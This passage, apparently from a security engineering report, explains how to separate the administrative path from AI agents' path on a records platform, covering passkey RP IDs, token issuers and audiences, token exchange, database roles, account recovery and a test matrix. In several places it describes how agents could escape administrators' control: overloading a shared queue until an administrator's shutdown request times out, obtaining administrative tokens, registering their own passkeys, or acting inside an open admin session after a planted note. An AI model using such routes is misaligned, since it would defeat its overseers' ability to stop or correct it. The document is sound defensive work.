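An agent can also keep an administrator out without gaining any new permission, by overloading the path they share. *Ring-0 by Default* looked for six mechanisms for tracking and limiting resource use and found none of them. The agents had no enforced limits on memory, open files, network traffic, sub-agent depth or model tokens. An agent stuck in a loop may therefore keep sending requests until something outside it intervenes.

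On a shared service, those requests compete with the administrator's. Suppose all requests wait in one queue, the service handles *μ* = 50 a second, and a group of agents sends *λ* = 80 a second. After *t* seconds, (*λ* − *μ*)*t* requests are waiting, so a new request has to wait

(*λ* − *μ*)*t* / *μ* seconds.

After ten minutes, the wait is 30 × 600 / 50 = 360 seconds, or six minutes. If the administrator's browser times out after 30 seconds, the administrator loses access after only 50 seconds of overload, when the wait reaches 30 seconds. The stuck request may be one to disable the agents.

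A role check does not help here because it controls what callers may do, not the order in which the service handles their requests. If the login service is overloaded too, the administrator can't sign in. If the administrator and the agents share a credential and the service limits requests per token, the agents can use up the administrator's allowance.

The service could reserve some capacity for administrators, but it would have to recognize their requests before they joined the queue. A separate endpoint makes this easier, though both paths can still fail if they share an overloaded database. The missing limits make this kind of lockout possible, but the experiments did not test for it.

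### When role checks are enough

A role check can fix some flaws without a separate administrative path. OSV's *CVE-2026-54449* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one in LangBot, a platform for running chatbots. Any logged-in user could change the settings for its tool servers and, through those settings, run commands of their choice on LangBot's own machine with the service's privileges. Letting only administrators change the settings would have stopped ordinary users from doing this.

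There is also a good argument for sharing a path, which is that the platform then has one set of checks to maintain, one log and one place to stop a misbehaving program. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that many platforms run their own background jobs with broad privileges, outside the controls they sell to customers. In its design, Kahuna, the platform's internal agents share an authorization endpoint, an emergency stop and a record of actions with the customers' agents. The internal agents' policies are in a separate namespace, enforced by an identity check, so a customer's policy can't accidentally authorize an internal action.

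Kahuna shows that an endpoint can be shared while identities and policies remain separate. On that basis, well-written role checks on one path are enough if several conditions hold:

- The agent can't obtain an administrator's credential or use an administrator's session.
- Every function applies the check, and the service denies any function, role or scope it doesn't recognize.
- The code that handles agent requests has no administrator secrets that a caller could make it use or reveal.
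- No credential on the agent path can change the rules, the roles or the stored approvals.
- Administrators have reserved capacity.

A company that meets these conditions has separated almost everything except the address. For a small internal tool with few functions, it could reasonably keep a shared address.

They are harder to meet on a large service that changes often. Suppose each of 214 routes has a one-in-200 chance of having the wrong check, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one route is wrong is 1 − 0.995²¹⁴, or about 66%. On a shared path, a single error on an administrative route may be enough to let an agent use it. On a separate path, the agent's token also has to pass the audience check, so a misspelt scope or an unlisted route would no longer be enough by itself. Errors in the two checks may not be independent, though, since the same team may have written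 both.

| Error | One path with role checks | Separate administrative path |
|---|---|---|
| The service misreads an agent's token as an administrator's | The agent gains administrative functions | The agent's service has no such functions, and the administrative service rejects the token |
| A new administrative function lacks a role check | Any caller may be able to use it | The agent's token still fails the audience check, if that check covers every request |
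| Code supplied by a caller reads the service's secrets | It may find an administrator's token | It finds none, if the services keep separate secrets |
| Agents overload the service | Administrators have to wait too | Administrators keep access, unless both paths rely on the overloaded part |
| The agent obtains an administrator's token or session | The agent can act as an administrator | The agent can act as an administrator |

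A second host name alone is not enough to provide the benefits in the last column. If agent.example.com and admin.example.com led to the same process, a flaw like the one in NovaFabric's rules engine could still expose the administrator's token to a caller on the agent path.

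## How can a separate administrative relying party be designed?

A separate administrative relying party needs its own passkeys for login and its own tokens for the requests that follow. On the records platform, admin.example.com must reject any passkey or token meant for agent.example.com. Existing standards support both rules, but a few convenient settings can override them without anyone noticing.

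### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a pair of keys. An authenticator, such as a phone or a USB security key, holds the private key, and the website stores the public key. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the latest version of the WebAuthn standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes how a website registers a passkey:

1. The server sends the browser an RP ID and a challenge, which is a random number for this occasion only.
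2. The browser checks that the page may use that RP ID.
3. The user approves, usually with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. The authenticator then creates the key pair and ties it to the RP ID.
4. The server checks the response and stores the public key in the user's account.

For each later login, the server sends a new challenge. The browser puts it in a short record, *C*, together with the page's origin, which is its address up to the host name and port, such as https://admin.example.com. The authenticator adds a record of its own, *A*, which starts with a hash of the RP ID and includes flags for whether the user was present and passed a PIN or fingerprint check. It then signs

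*A* ‖ SHA-256(*C*)

where ‖ joins two strings and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The server verifies the signature with the public key.

The browser fills in the origin, so a script can't substitute another site's. Passkeys suit administrators but not unattended agents, because a person has to approve each login. On the agent path, an employee logs in at agent.example.com and the agent receives a token.

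### Which pages can use a passkey

The default RP ID is the host name of the page that registers the passkey. The page can choose a parent domain instead, but not a public suffix such as com or co.uk. Normally, a page can request a passkey only if the page's host name is the RP ID or a subdomain of it.

| Page that requests the passkey | RP ID agent.example.com | RP ID admin.example.com | RP ID example.com |
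|---|---|---|---|
| agent.example.com | Yes | No | Yes |
| admin.example.com | No | Yes | Yes |
| reports.admin.example.com | No | Yes | Yes |
| example.com | No | No | Yes |

Each service should use its own full host name as its RP ID, because a passkey whose RP ID is admin.example.com doesn't work at agent.example.com. If both services used example.com instead, pages on either host could request the same passkeys, and the browser would no longer keep the services apart. web.dev's *Manage passkeys across multiple domains and apps with RP ID* gives a similar example, in which a passkey for login.example.com doesn't work at shop.example.com.

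W3C's rule lets pages on subdomains of admin.example.com use its RP ID. Pages on other ports of the same host can use it too, because an RP ID contains no port number. This is looser than web.dev's description, which says a specific RP ID works on its exact origin. Under W3C's rule, a forgotten test page at admin.example.com:8443 could ask for an administrator's passkey. The company should keep uploaded files, test sites and other teams' pages off admin.example.com and its subdomains, on every port.

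### What the server has to check

The browser decides whether a page may ask for a passkey, and the server decides whether to accept the result. W3C sets out the server's checks in detail. For a login at admin.example.com, the main ones are:

| Check | What the server requires | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The value it sent for this login | A replay of an earlier login |
| Origin | Exactly https://admin.example.com | A response from any other page, port or subdomain |
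| Frame | No login from inside another site's page | A page that embeds the login to mislead the user |
| RP ID hash | The hash of admin.example.com | A passkey for example.com or agent.example.com |
| User verification | The flag for a PIN, fingerprint or similar check | A login with only a touch |
| Signature | A match with the stored public key | A caller without the private key |

The default user verification setting, "preferred", accepts a login even if the authenticator didn't verify the user. An administrative service should set it to "required" and check the user-verified flag in the response. The flag doesn't identify which person was verified. W3C points out that several people may know one device's PIN or have fingerprints enrolled on it.

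The origin check is easy to get wrong. Duende Software's *Deep-Dive Into Relying Party ID and Origin With Passkeys* describes a server that uses example.com as its RP ID and accepts any origin ending in that name. Customers on separate subdomains could then use each other's passkeys, and a script on a subdomain for user uploads could also create and use passkeys. The article recommends checking the origin against a fixed list.

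However, its sample code for such a list accepts a request if it did not come from another site's frame or if its origin is on the list. Any request made outside such a frame therefore passes, whatever its origin. The server should require both conditions.

### How Related Origin Requests can undo the separation

The RP ID rule is inconvenient for companies with several domains, because a passkey for example.com doesn't work at example.co.uk. Related Origin Requests relax the rule by letting a website publish a file at /.well-known/webauthn that lists other origins allowed to use its RP ID. When a page asks for an RP ID that doesn't match its host name, the browser downloads the file from the RP ID's domain and continues if the page's origin is on the list. Nalpas's *Allow passkey reuse across your sites with Related Origin Requests* demonstrates two sites where a passkey created on either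 one works on both.

Suppose a developer wants to spare administrators a second passkey and publishes this file at admin.example.com:

```json
{ "origins": ["https://agent.example.com"] }
```

Pages at agent.example.com can now request an administrator's passkey, and the RP ID hash in the response will be correct. Only the server's origin check could still reject the login, and the developer would probably have added agent.example.com to the list of allowed origins, since the shared passkey wouldn't work there otherwise.

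The size limit on the file doesn't prevent this. W3C requires browsers that support the feature to accept at least five labels, and Nalpas gives Chrome's maximum as five. A label is the distinctive part of a domain name, so all hosts under example.com share the label "example" and together count only once.

Browsers also follow HTTPS redirects when they download the file. If admin.example.com redirects requests for unknown addresses to the company's public website, whoever edits that website could supply the list. The administrative service should instead return an error at the file's address. Publishing a file there changes who can log in later, so it is a control-plane action even if it looks like editing a web page.

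According to Nalpas, Chrome and Safari support the feature, while Firefox was still considering it in January 2026. A developer who tests only in a browser that doesn't support it could wrongly conclude that the two hosts are separate.

### One team's decision

Raxx's *ADR 0012 — Console WebAuthn* (2026) records how a small software team chose an RP ID for its operator console. Customers log in at raxx.app or through a phone app, both of which use the RP ID raxx.app. Staff use console.raxx.app, where their roles range from read-only to "superadmin". On 22 April 2026 the team first leaned towards one shared RP ID with a role check, but later that day gave the console its own RP ID.

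The timing made the decision cheap. Nobody had registered a passkey yet, so the change was one line of configuration, whereas a later change would have forced everyone to register again. The main cost is that a person who is both a customer and an operator needs two passkeys. The team rejected three alternatives:

| Alternative | Why the team rejected it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| One RP ID, with a server check that rejects non-administrators | The browser would offer customer passkeys at the console, and the boundary would depend on one check | Sound, for the same reason that a role check alone is fragile |
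| An unrelated domain, such as raxx-console.com | More work, with no security benefit over a subdomain | There is some benefit, because an unrelated domain can't request raxx.app passkeys |
| One RP ID, with stricter user verification for administrators | Verification applies to each login and doesn't sort passkeys by role | Correct |

The record also claims that the browser won't offer customer passkeys at the console, or console passkeys at the customer site. Only the claim about console passkeys follows from the standard. The console is a subdomain of raxx.app, so its pages could request a customer passkey if somebody changed the RP ID in their configuration. The console's server would then have to reject the passkey by checking the RP ID hash. The records platform avoids this weakness because neither agent.example.com nor admin.example.com is a subdomain of the other.

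The decision was made before the product launched and has nothing to do with AI agents. It shows that a small team can make this choice with little effort, but not how well the separation works in use.

### Separate tokens

After an administrator logs in, their browser or command-line tool makes requests with a token. Separate passkeys are of limited use if both services accept the same tokens. This can easily happen when a company has one login service for everything, which Duende Software suggests as a simpler way to handle many domains. People would then log in once at an address such as login.example.com, and the separation would depend entirely on the tokens.

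A token's payload is the part that states whom and what it is for. On the records platform, an agent's token could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://agent.example.com/login",
  "sub": "employee-482",
  "act": { "sub": "records-agent" },
  "client_id": "records-agent",
  "aud": "https://agent.example.com",
  "scope": "records.read records.edit",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" }
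}
```

An administrator's token could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://admin.example.com/login",
  "sub": "administrator-17",
  "client_id": "admin-console",
  "aud": "https://admin.example.com",
  "scope": "records.purge",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-console-key" }
}
```

The field "iss" names the issuer, the login service that signed the token. "sub" is the person whose authority the token carries, and "act" is the agent acting for them. "aud" is the audience, the token's intended recipient. "iat" and "exp" are the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970. The key fingerprints here are placeholders.

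Separation starts with giving the agent and the console their own client registrations. A client registration is the login service's entry for an application that may request tokens. The agent's entry lists agent.example.com as its only audience and contains no administrative scope. If the two shared one registration, the login service couldn't distinguish the agent's token requests from the console's.

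The audience field is only as reliable as the issuer that fills it in. If both services trust one issuer, a bad registration or a stolen signing key could produce a valid-looking token for admin.example.com. With a separate issuer and separate signing keys, a mistake at the agent's login service can't create an administrative token. Separate keys under one issuer give some of this protection if the administrative service accepts only tokens signed with its own key.

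The administrator's token lasts five minutes, while the agent's lasts an hour, and the shorter lifetime limits what a thief can do with a copy. Proof of possession also makes a copied token useless without a private key. In DPoP, a standard method, the token contains a fingerprint of the caller's public key, and the caller signs each request with the matching private key. Proof of possession doesn't stop a program that can get requests signed with the real key.

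Many agents don't yet have tokens of this kind. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry analysis in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% used shared API keys for them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a study of 5,205 open-source servers for agent tools, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. A simple fixed key has no audience field to check, so a company would have to replace such keys or at least make sure the administrative service accepts none of them.

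### An agent token at the administrative service

Suppose the agent sends a purge request to admin.example.com with the token above, a few minutes after receiving it.

| Check | What admin.example.com requires | What the agent presents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The administrative login | The agent login | Fail |
| Signature | The administrative login's key | The agent login's key | Fail |
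| Audience | admin.example.com | agent.example.com | Fail |
| Application | admin-console | records-agent | Fail |
| Expiry | A time in the future | A time in the future | Pass |
| Proof of possession | A signature with the key named in the token | A signature with that key | Pass |
| Scope | records.purge | records.read, records.edit | Fail |

The service stops at the first failure, so it rejects the request because of its issuer and never checks the scope. The other rows show what would happen if somebody broke a check. If the service treated the agent's scope as an administrator's, as NovaFabric once did with unrecognized scopes, four other checks would still reject the token. If the issuer and key were shared, the audience check would be the first to fail.

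One library usually performs most of these checks, so a developer who turns off token validation to fix an urgent problem may turn off several at once. Checking expiry and proof of possession doesn't separate the services, because a legitimate agent has a current token and the right key.

### Token exchange

An agent often needs to call a service other than the one its token names. Token exchange lets it give its token to a login service and receive one for the other service. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe how a large company does this with a gateway in front of dozens of tool servers. When an agent works for a logged-in user, the process has three steps:

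1. The agent obtains a token, *T*₁, that carries the user's identity. Its audience is the agent application itself.
2. The agent sends *T*₁ to the login service, which checks it and issues a second token, *T*₂, for the gateway.
3. The gateway checks *T*₂, which names the user in "sub" and the agent in "act". If one agent passes work to another, each exchange adds a further level to "act".

According to Kumar and colleagues, the most common configuration mistake is to have the login service check that the audience of *T*₁ is the gateway, when it should check for the agent application. *T*₁ doesn't name the gateway, so valid exchanges fail.

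The quick fixes are worse than the mistake. If a developer turns off the audience check, the login service will exchange tokens meant for any application. If the developer issues *T*₁ for the gateway from the start, the agent can skip the exchange, and the gateway's log will no longer record that an agent was involved.

The bigger danger for the records platform is that the login service might exchange the agent's token for one addressed to admin.example.com. The agent would then gain administrative permissions through a valid procedure, and the administrative service would receive a token with the correct audience. The closure calculation for policy imports should include this exchange, because it lets a caller turn one set of permissions into another. The login service should keep a list of permitted source and target pairs, none with admin.example.com as the target.

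Kumar and colleagues serve people and unattended automations through one endpoint, arguing that two servers would double the work and split the catalogue of tools. A shared endpoint is reasonable when people and automations do the same ordinary work, such as reading mail. Their gateway also prevents an automation from obtaining a user's token.

But in their design, an agent working for a logged-in user inherits that user's role, so an administrator's agent is also an administrator. An administrator on the records platform therefore needs separate everyday and administrative accounts. Agents may act for the everyday account, but no login service issues them tokens for the administrative one.

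### A credential that lists its relying parties

The service that receives a token checks its audience. Ganesan proposes a further restriction on the agent's side. A background program called the Agent Authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each relying party. When the agent logs in, the program that runs it takes the destination's address from the live connection. The model can request an action but can't choose which address is signed, just as a web page can't choose its own origin.

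A person sets the limits by signing a mandate with a passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge. The mandate specifies:

- the agent credential it covers
- the relying parties where the agent may use that credential
- the permitted actions, and which of them need a person's fresh approval
- the Agent Authenticator that holds the key, and how well the hardware must protect it
- whether the agent may pass work to another agent, which can never receive wider limits
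- an expiry date

On the records platform, the mandate would list agent.example.com and omit admin.example.com. If a misleading document led the agent to contact the administrative service, the Agent Authenticator would not sign, and it would have no key for that service anyway.

The relying party then makes its own checks, in this order:

1. The credential exists, and nobody has revoked it.
2. The RP ID and origin are the relying party's own.
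3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The credential's counter, which rises with each use, is higher than before.
6. The mandate matches the registered one and hasn't expired.
7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The key's protection meets both the mandate's requirement and the relying party's own.
9. If the action needs a person's approval, a valid approval for this exact action is attached.

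The relying party issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key only after these checks pass. An agent credential fails step 1 at admin.example.com because that service never registers agent credentials. If somebody registered one by mistake, a signature made for agent.example.com would still fail step 2.

In step 5, Ganesan treats a counter that hasn't risen as a sign of a copied key and revokes the credential. For ordinary passkeys, W3C calls this a signal but not proof, because responses can also arrive out of order. An agent that sends several requests at once could easily trigger this and lose its credential even though its key wasn't copied.

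A mandate is also a set of authorization rules, so signing one is a control-plane action whenever it expands what the agent may do. If any employee could sign a mandate listing admin.example.com, the list would protect very little. The platform should accept new mandates only within limits that an administrator has set, and the administrative service should refuse agent credentials regardless of their mandates.

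Nobody has built the full design yet, and its security analysis is informal. Ganesan also acknowledges that on most desktop computers the hardware can't identify which program requested a signature. The Agent Authenticator has to identify the program in software, and an attacker who controls the machine can defeat that check. The separate audience and issuer don't depend on this proposal and use methods that login services already support.

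### Enrolling administrators

Somebody has to register the first administrator's passkey before there is an administrator to approve it. If the service gave the role to whoever opened the setup page first, that could be a stranger or even an agent exploring the platform. A safer procedure relies on access to the server itself:

1. The installation program displays a one-time code on the server's own console. The code expires after, say, 15 minutes, and the program doesn't write it to a log that an agent might read.
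2. The first administrator uses the code to register two security keys. A second administrator registers two more in the same sitting.
3. The service closes the setup page permanently. After that, an existing administrator must approve each new one with a fresh passkey login.

Google Ads has a comparable rule for changes to user access. It began requiring a passkey for these changes on 15 July 2026, according to *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, from the marketing news site PPC Land. Agencies that had shared one login then had to give each person who made such changes an individual account.

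W3C gives the example of an employer that mails a remote employee a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN by another channel. An agent that can read the employee's messages might see the PIN but wouldn't have the key.

Software can imitate an authenticator. W3C defines virtual authenticators for automated website testing, and the test program can set one to approve every request and report successful user verification. A virtual authenticator can't copy an administrator's existing hardware key, but an agent that controls a browser and reaches the page for adding passkeys might be able to register a passkey of its own.

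The administrative service can prevent this with attestation, which here means signed evidence of the authenticator's make and model. It should accept only models that the company issues. Adding a key should also require a fresh login with an existing key, because an open session doesn't show that the administrator is at the keyboard.

The service also has to decide whether to accept synced passkeys, which a user's devices share through an online account. A flag in the authenticator's data shows whether a passkey can be backed up this way, and it never changes after registration. Synced passkeys are convenient when somebody loses a phone, and Raxx allows them for its console. But anyone who takes over the online account may obtain the administrator's passkey, and so may an agent on another of the administrator's devices if it can get past the user check. A passkey that never leaves one device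 is safer for a service that can purge records.

### Recovery

A user who loses the device holding such a passkey also loses access. PPC Land explains that the user then needs another registered authenticator or a way to recover the account.

Account recovery can easily become the weakest route into the service. If admin.example.com emailed a reset link to anyone who reported a lost key, an agent with access to the administrator's mailbox could request the link and use it to register a new passkey. A support agent with permission to reset logins would pose the same risk. Neither the RP ID nor the token checks would stop either agent, because the new passkey would be valid.

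Recovery therefore has to stay on the administrative path:

| What happened | How the administrator regains access |
|---|---|
| An administrator loses one key | They log in with their second key, revoke the lost one and register a replacement |
| An administrator loses both keys | Another administrator confirms their identity in person or by video, revokes both keys and approves new ones |
| All administrators lose their keys | Two people open a safe that contains a spare registered key |

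Each recovery should notify every administrator through a channel that no agent controls. Revoking a key should also end any sessions opened with it. The company should keep the spare key in a different building from the other keys and test it once or twice a year.

This arrangement is a burden for a company with one administrator. That person could keep a second key at home and give the spare to a lawyer or business partner. A recovery email is easier, but it lets anyone who can read the mailbox gain administrator access, and many companies want agents to read mailboxes.

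### Browser profiles and open sessions

A passkey protects the login. After that, the server typically sets a cookie, a value the browser sends with each later request, and doesn't require the passkey again. The administrative service should set its cookie for admin.example.com only. If it set the cookie for example.com, the browser would also send it to agent.example.com, and the agent's service would receive the administrator's session.

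Each browser profile has its own cookies, extensions and saved logins. An administrator can keep one profile for admin.example.com, with no browsing agent or unnecessary extensions, and do everyday work in another. An agent in the everyday profile then has no administrative cookie to send.

However, profiles are only folders on a disk, so a coding agent that runs under the same user account may be able to read the administrative profile or open a browser with it. A separate user account on the computer is a stronger barrier, and a separate computer is stronger still.

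A separate relying party does not help if the agent operates inside a signed-in administrative session, as the browser agents described earlier could. If a note in a watcher's description leads such an agent to submit a purge, the request comes from the correct origin with a valid cookie. Any token the console uses has the correct issuer and audience, and the browser supplies the proof of possession, so every check passes.

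A short token lifetime may not limit the damage either. In the gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe, the server keeps the user's token and gives the browser only a session reference. The gateway renews the token when it expires, without asking the user, so a five-minute token could support a session that lasts all day. The administrative service should therefore limit the session itself, perhaps to 15 minutes, and then require a new passkey login.

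Even 15 minutes is enough time for an agent to purge records or import a policy. Administrators should keep agents out of any browser signed in at admin.example.com, and the service should require a new approval for each purge or import, valid only for that exact action.

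## What must be separated behind the login, and how is it tested?

Separate logins protect the administrative path only if the programs behind them also have separate permissions. Suppose agent.example.com and admin.example.com have their own passkeys, issuers and tokens, but both services connect to the database with one account that can read, change and delete everything. The token checks control which requests each service accepts, but not what the agent service can do to the database. If a flaw in the agent service's search function lets a caller add a command to a query, the database runs that command with the account's full permissions, just as it would if the administrative service had sent it.

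Let *H* be the set of credentials that the agent service holds. A caller who takes control of that service gains up to Eff(*H*), regardless of what the caller's own token allows. Separate logins don't change Eff(*H*), so the company has to reduce it in the layers behind the login.

### Layer by layer

| Layer | What separation adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Listener (the address and port where a program accepts connections) and network route | The agent's machine can't reach the administrative login, so it can't exploit a flaw there | Administrators need a private route, which may fail in an emergency |
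| Process and host | A caller who takes over the agent service can't read the administrative service's memory or files | The company deploys, monitors and patches two programs |
| Service account | Other systems can give the two services different permissions | There are more accounts to review |
| Database role | The database refuses a purge from the agent service | Each new feature needs its own database permissions |
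| Secrets | A leak from the agent service doesn't expose an administrative key | The company stores and replaces two sets of keys |
| Policy store | The agent service can read the rules but can't change them | New rules take time to reach the agent service |
| Audit log | Neither service can erase the record of its actions | Storage costs rise, and actions slow down if each one waits for its log entry |

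*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies most of these layers to agents that manage software on Kubernetes. The network rules let an agent reach only the name service, a gateway for tool calls and the address of its model. The agent has no route to the Kubernetes API server, which receives all changes to the system. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and make the changes.

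Such rules have to identify outside services by host name because the services' IP addresses change. Cloud companies support this unevenly. Microsoft sells it as an add-on that may slow down above about 1,000 requests a second per pod (a group of containers). Amazon's Kubernetes service requires extra software to do it.

Separating processes depends mainly on what else runs on the same machine. Ordinary containers share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so one kernel flaw can let a program escape from its container. Podala Narasimha therefore runs code written by agents in short-lived sandboxes with stronger isolation and no credentials. On the records platform, the administrative service should not share a machine with agent-written code.

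On Kubernetes, each agent and each type of tool server also gets its own service account. A rule at the API server bars agents' accounts from deleting workloads or scaling them to zero. This rule still applies if an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway.

However, the sample rule matches only accounts in the agents' own namespace, a named section of the system. In the full architecture, the tool servers send the changes from accounts in a different namespace. According to the description of that architecture, the rules should cover both kinds of account, but a company that copied only the sample would leave the tool servers' requests unchecked.

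Database roles need the same precision. On the records platform, some of the PostgreSQL permissions could be:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON records TO agent_service;
GRANT UPDATE (name, address, delete_requested)
  ON records TO agent_service;
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON records TO admin_service;
```

The agent service can edit two fields and request a deletion, but it can't remove a row. When it changes a record, code inside the database saves the old values in a history table. For a deletion, that code also calculates the purge time. If the agent service could write the purge time, a caller who controlled that service could set it to yesterday, and the platform's timer would purge the record at its next run. Neither service's account should own the table, because in PostgreSQL a table's owner can drop the table or restore the owner's own permissions on it.

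These roles don't limit which customers' records the agent service can read. Both services still depend on the same database server and on whoever administers it.

Access to the audit log has to be divided among the people who run it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a log in which each entry is signed and contains a hash of earlier ones. An operator with access to both the database and the signing key could still rewrite the log and sign it again. A customer with an earlier copy could detect the change but not prevent it. Giving access to the database and the signing key to different people makes rewriting the log harder.

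Signing every entry before the action proceeds also creates a queue. The alternative is to save the entry first and sign it shortly afterwards, which leaves a brief period when someone could alter it undetected.

### Published designs

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies separate agent and administrative interfaces for the same application. Agents use addresses that begin with /api/agent/v1, and administrators use addresses that begin with /api/agent-admin/v1. A write request from an agent normally produces a draft for a person to review. The administrative interface must let people approve or reject these drafts, create and revoke agents' keys, change policy, and export the audit log. An agent's credentials must not be enough to approve a high-risk draft or read the audit log.

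But OpenPort leaves some control-plane actions on the agent interface. One of its sample tools permanently deletes a transaction, and an administrator can let agents run selected tools without review for a limited period. During that period, high-risk tools require a written justification and, if configured, a hash of the previewed effects and a key that prevents duplicate execution, but an agent can supply all three. On the records platform, such a period could not include purges.

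OpenPort comes with a small prototype that passes 20 unit tests, including tests of draft approval and immediate revocation. Its administrative login is deliberately minimal, and Zhu and colleagues advise against using it in production. They list tests of administrative security as future work, so the prototype provides little evidence about the security of the administrative interface, which matters most for control-plane actions.

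SuperLocalMemory, a program that stores agents' memories, keeps one registry of permitted operations for all its interfaces. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 18 registered kinds of operation. The registry checks the caller's identity and role, then the transport, the channel that carried the request, such as the dashboard, the command line or MCP. A transport rule could accept a purge from the dashboard and refuse the same purge over MCP, even from a caller with the right role.

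The registry refuses unregistered operations in its company and remote modes but allows them in local modes. Allowing them is convenient on a personal computer, but coding agents often run there too. If a developer adds a purge command and forgets to register it, a local agent may be able to run it, whereas NovaFabric's route table would deny it to everyone.

Only the main web route for saving memories and the program's own data ingestion go through the full set of checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that some MCP tools and commands run only the registry check, and that other routes are still being converted.

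Arbiter, a proxy that authorizes agents' requests, puts its administrative functions on a separate port. According to the *Admin API Reference*, every administrative request must include a fixed key. The same key lets a caller register an agent, choose its trust level, issue its token and reload the policy. The documentation describes no narrower administrative roles.

Anyone who finds the key can therefore create a trusted agent, and the key doesn't identify who used it. The separate port helps only if a firewall blocks agents from reaching it. A program that can write to the policy file doesn't need the key, because its changes take effect when Arbiter next reads the file.

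Kahuna, the platform in *Five Primitives*, refuses any action that its operators have not defined and records the attempt. An agent may repeat a refused request thousands of times, so Kahuna keeps one row for each combination of organization and action type. It stores the names of the parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive. The refusal doesn't depend on the recording, so a full or broken table can't let the action through. Operators can use the records to see what agents are attempting and decide which actions to define.

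| Design | An operation it doesn't recognize | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPort | Refuses it | Specification with a minimal prototype |
| SuperLocalMemory | Depends on the mode | Released software, with full checks on some routes |
| Arbiter | The documentation gives no rule | Documented product, with no published account of its use |
| Kahuna | Refuses and records it | Running in a small number of private pilots |
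| Kubernetes architecture | The gateway refuses it | Reference design, without measurements |

### A test matrix

In the tests below, the standard web response 401 means that the credential is missing or invalid, 403 means that a valid credential lacks permission, and 404 means that the address doesn't exist.

| Test | Expected result | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Send a purge to admin.example.com with a valid agent token | 401 | The record still exists, and the log gives the failed check |
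| Send an edit to agent.example.com with a valid administrative token | 401 | The record is unchanged, and the token doesn't appear in the service's logs |
| Call an unknown route with any valid token | 404 | No code for another route ran |
| Call a route that has no access rule | 403 for everyone, including administrators | The log identifies the missing rule |
| Use a correctly signed token with the misspelt scope "records.purg" | 403 | The service didn't substitute a broader scope |
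| Connect to the database from the agent's machine | No connection | The same connection works from the agent service |
| Send DELETE with the agent service's database account | Permission denied | The row still exists |
| Revoke an administrator, then use their token and open session | 401 for both | Purges they had queued don't run without a new approval |
| Take the administrative service offline | Ordinary reads and edits continue, while control-plane actions fail | The agent service doesn't take over the missing functions, and scheduled purges wait |

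A rejected agent token tests only the issuer check, because the service stops at the first failure. To test the audience check, the company needs a token signed by its administrative login and correct in every field except the audience. It needs a similar token for each of the other fields.

Another useful test case is a copied token used without the matching private key. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) tests a gateway with this case and with a token that lacks the required permission. The gateway is for organizations that train a model together without sharing their data.

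A response code alone doesn't show that the service blocked an action, since a faulty service could delete a record and then return 403. A timeout or crash doesn't count as a refusal either, because the request might have succeeded on another attempt. Each refusal test also needs a similar request that should succeed, because otherwise a service that rejected everything would pass.

A check can be present and still do nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found ten mechanisms in their own software that ran without the intended effect or gave no one a way to notice that they had failed. One of Kahuna's components was supposed to verify log entries but verified none for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Disabling one check at a time in a copy of the software is a good way to find such faults. If every test still passes, the tests don't cover that check.

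Revocation is difficult to test if the service verifies tokens by signature alone, because a revoked five-minute token still works until it expires. OpenPort requires revocation to take effect immediately and recommends tokens that the server looks up on each request. The administrative service receives few requests, so the lookups should add little load.

The offline test depends on where the agent service gets its rules. Every agent action on Kahuna needs a decision from a central service, so an outage of that service stops every agent. The agent service on the records platform keeps a read-only copy of the policy and can continue ordinary work without the administrative service. The agent service should refuse requests if it can't read a valid policy.

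During such an outage, however, administrators can't use the administrative service to disable an agent, so they need another way. Podala Narasimha recommends one rehearsed procedure that revokes the agent's identity, shuts it down, blocks its network access and ends its gateway sessions.

### A benchmark of agent runtimes

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested some of these checks in runtimes, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The benchmark uses eight invariants, which are rules that must hold for every request:

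1. A tool description or document can't grant authority.
2. A person's approval can't replace a missing permission.
3. The runtime checks the resource that the tool will actually use, even if the caller names another.
4. A permission belongs to a particular caller, who may be acting for the owner.
5. It covers specified operations and resources, and ends when it expires or someone revokes it.
6. When a caller explicitly transfers stored data, the runtime checks who owns the data and whether the destination accepts that kind.
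7. Every refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. An approval applies to one request and works only once.

A script made the same requests under five configurations. The connection checks in the table include whether the caller owns a resource and the format of the request. HCP is Liu's own runtime, which tracks tasks and stored data. The separate gateway enforces the same invariants with an access list and different code.

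| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Attacks prevented | Legitimate tasks completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization | 18 | 0 | 25 |
| Connection checks, all prompts approved | 11 | 7 | 24 |
| Connection checks, high-risk prompts declined | 3 | 14 (one inconclusive) | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 18 | 25 |
| Separate gateway | 0 | 18 | 25 |

Declining every high-risk prompt stopped ten more legitimate tasks than approving them all, and still let three attacks through. HCP and the gateway had the same results, which suggests that the checks matter more than whether one central runtime performs them. But Liu built both to enforce the same eight rules and designed the attacks around those rules, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears.

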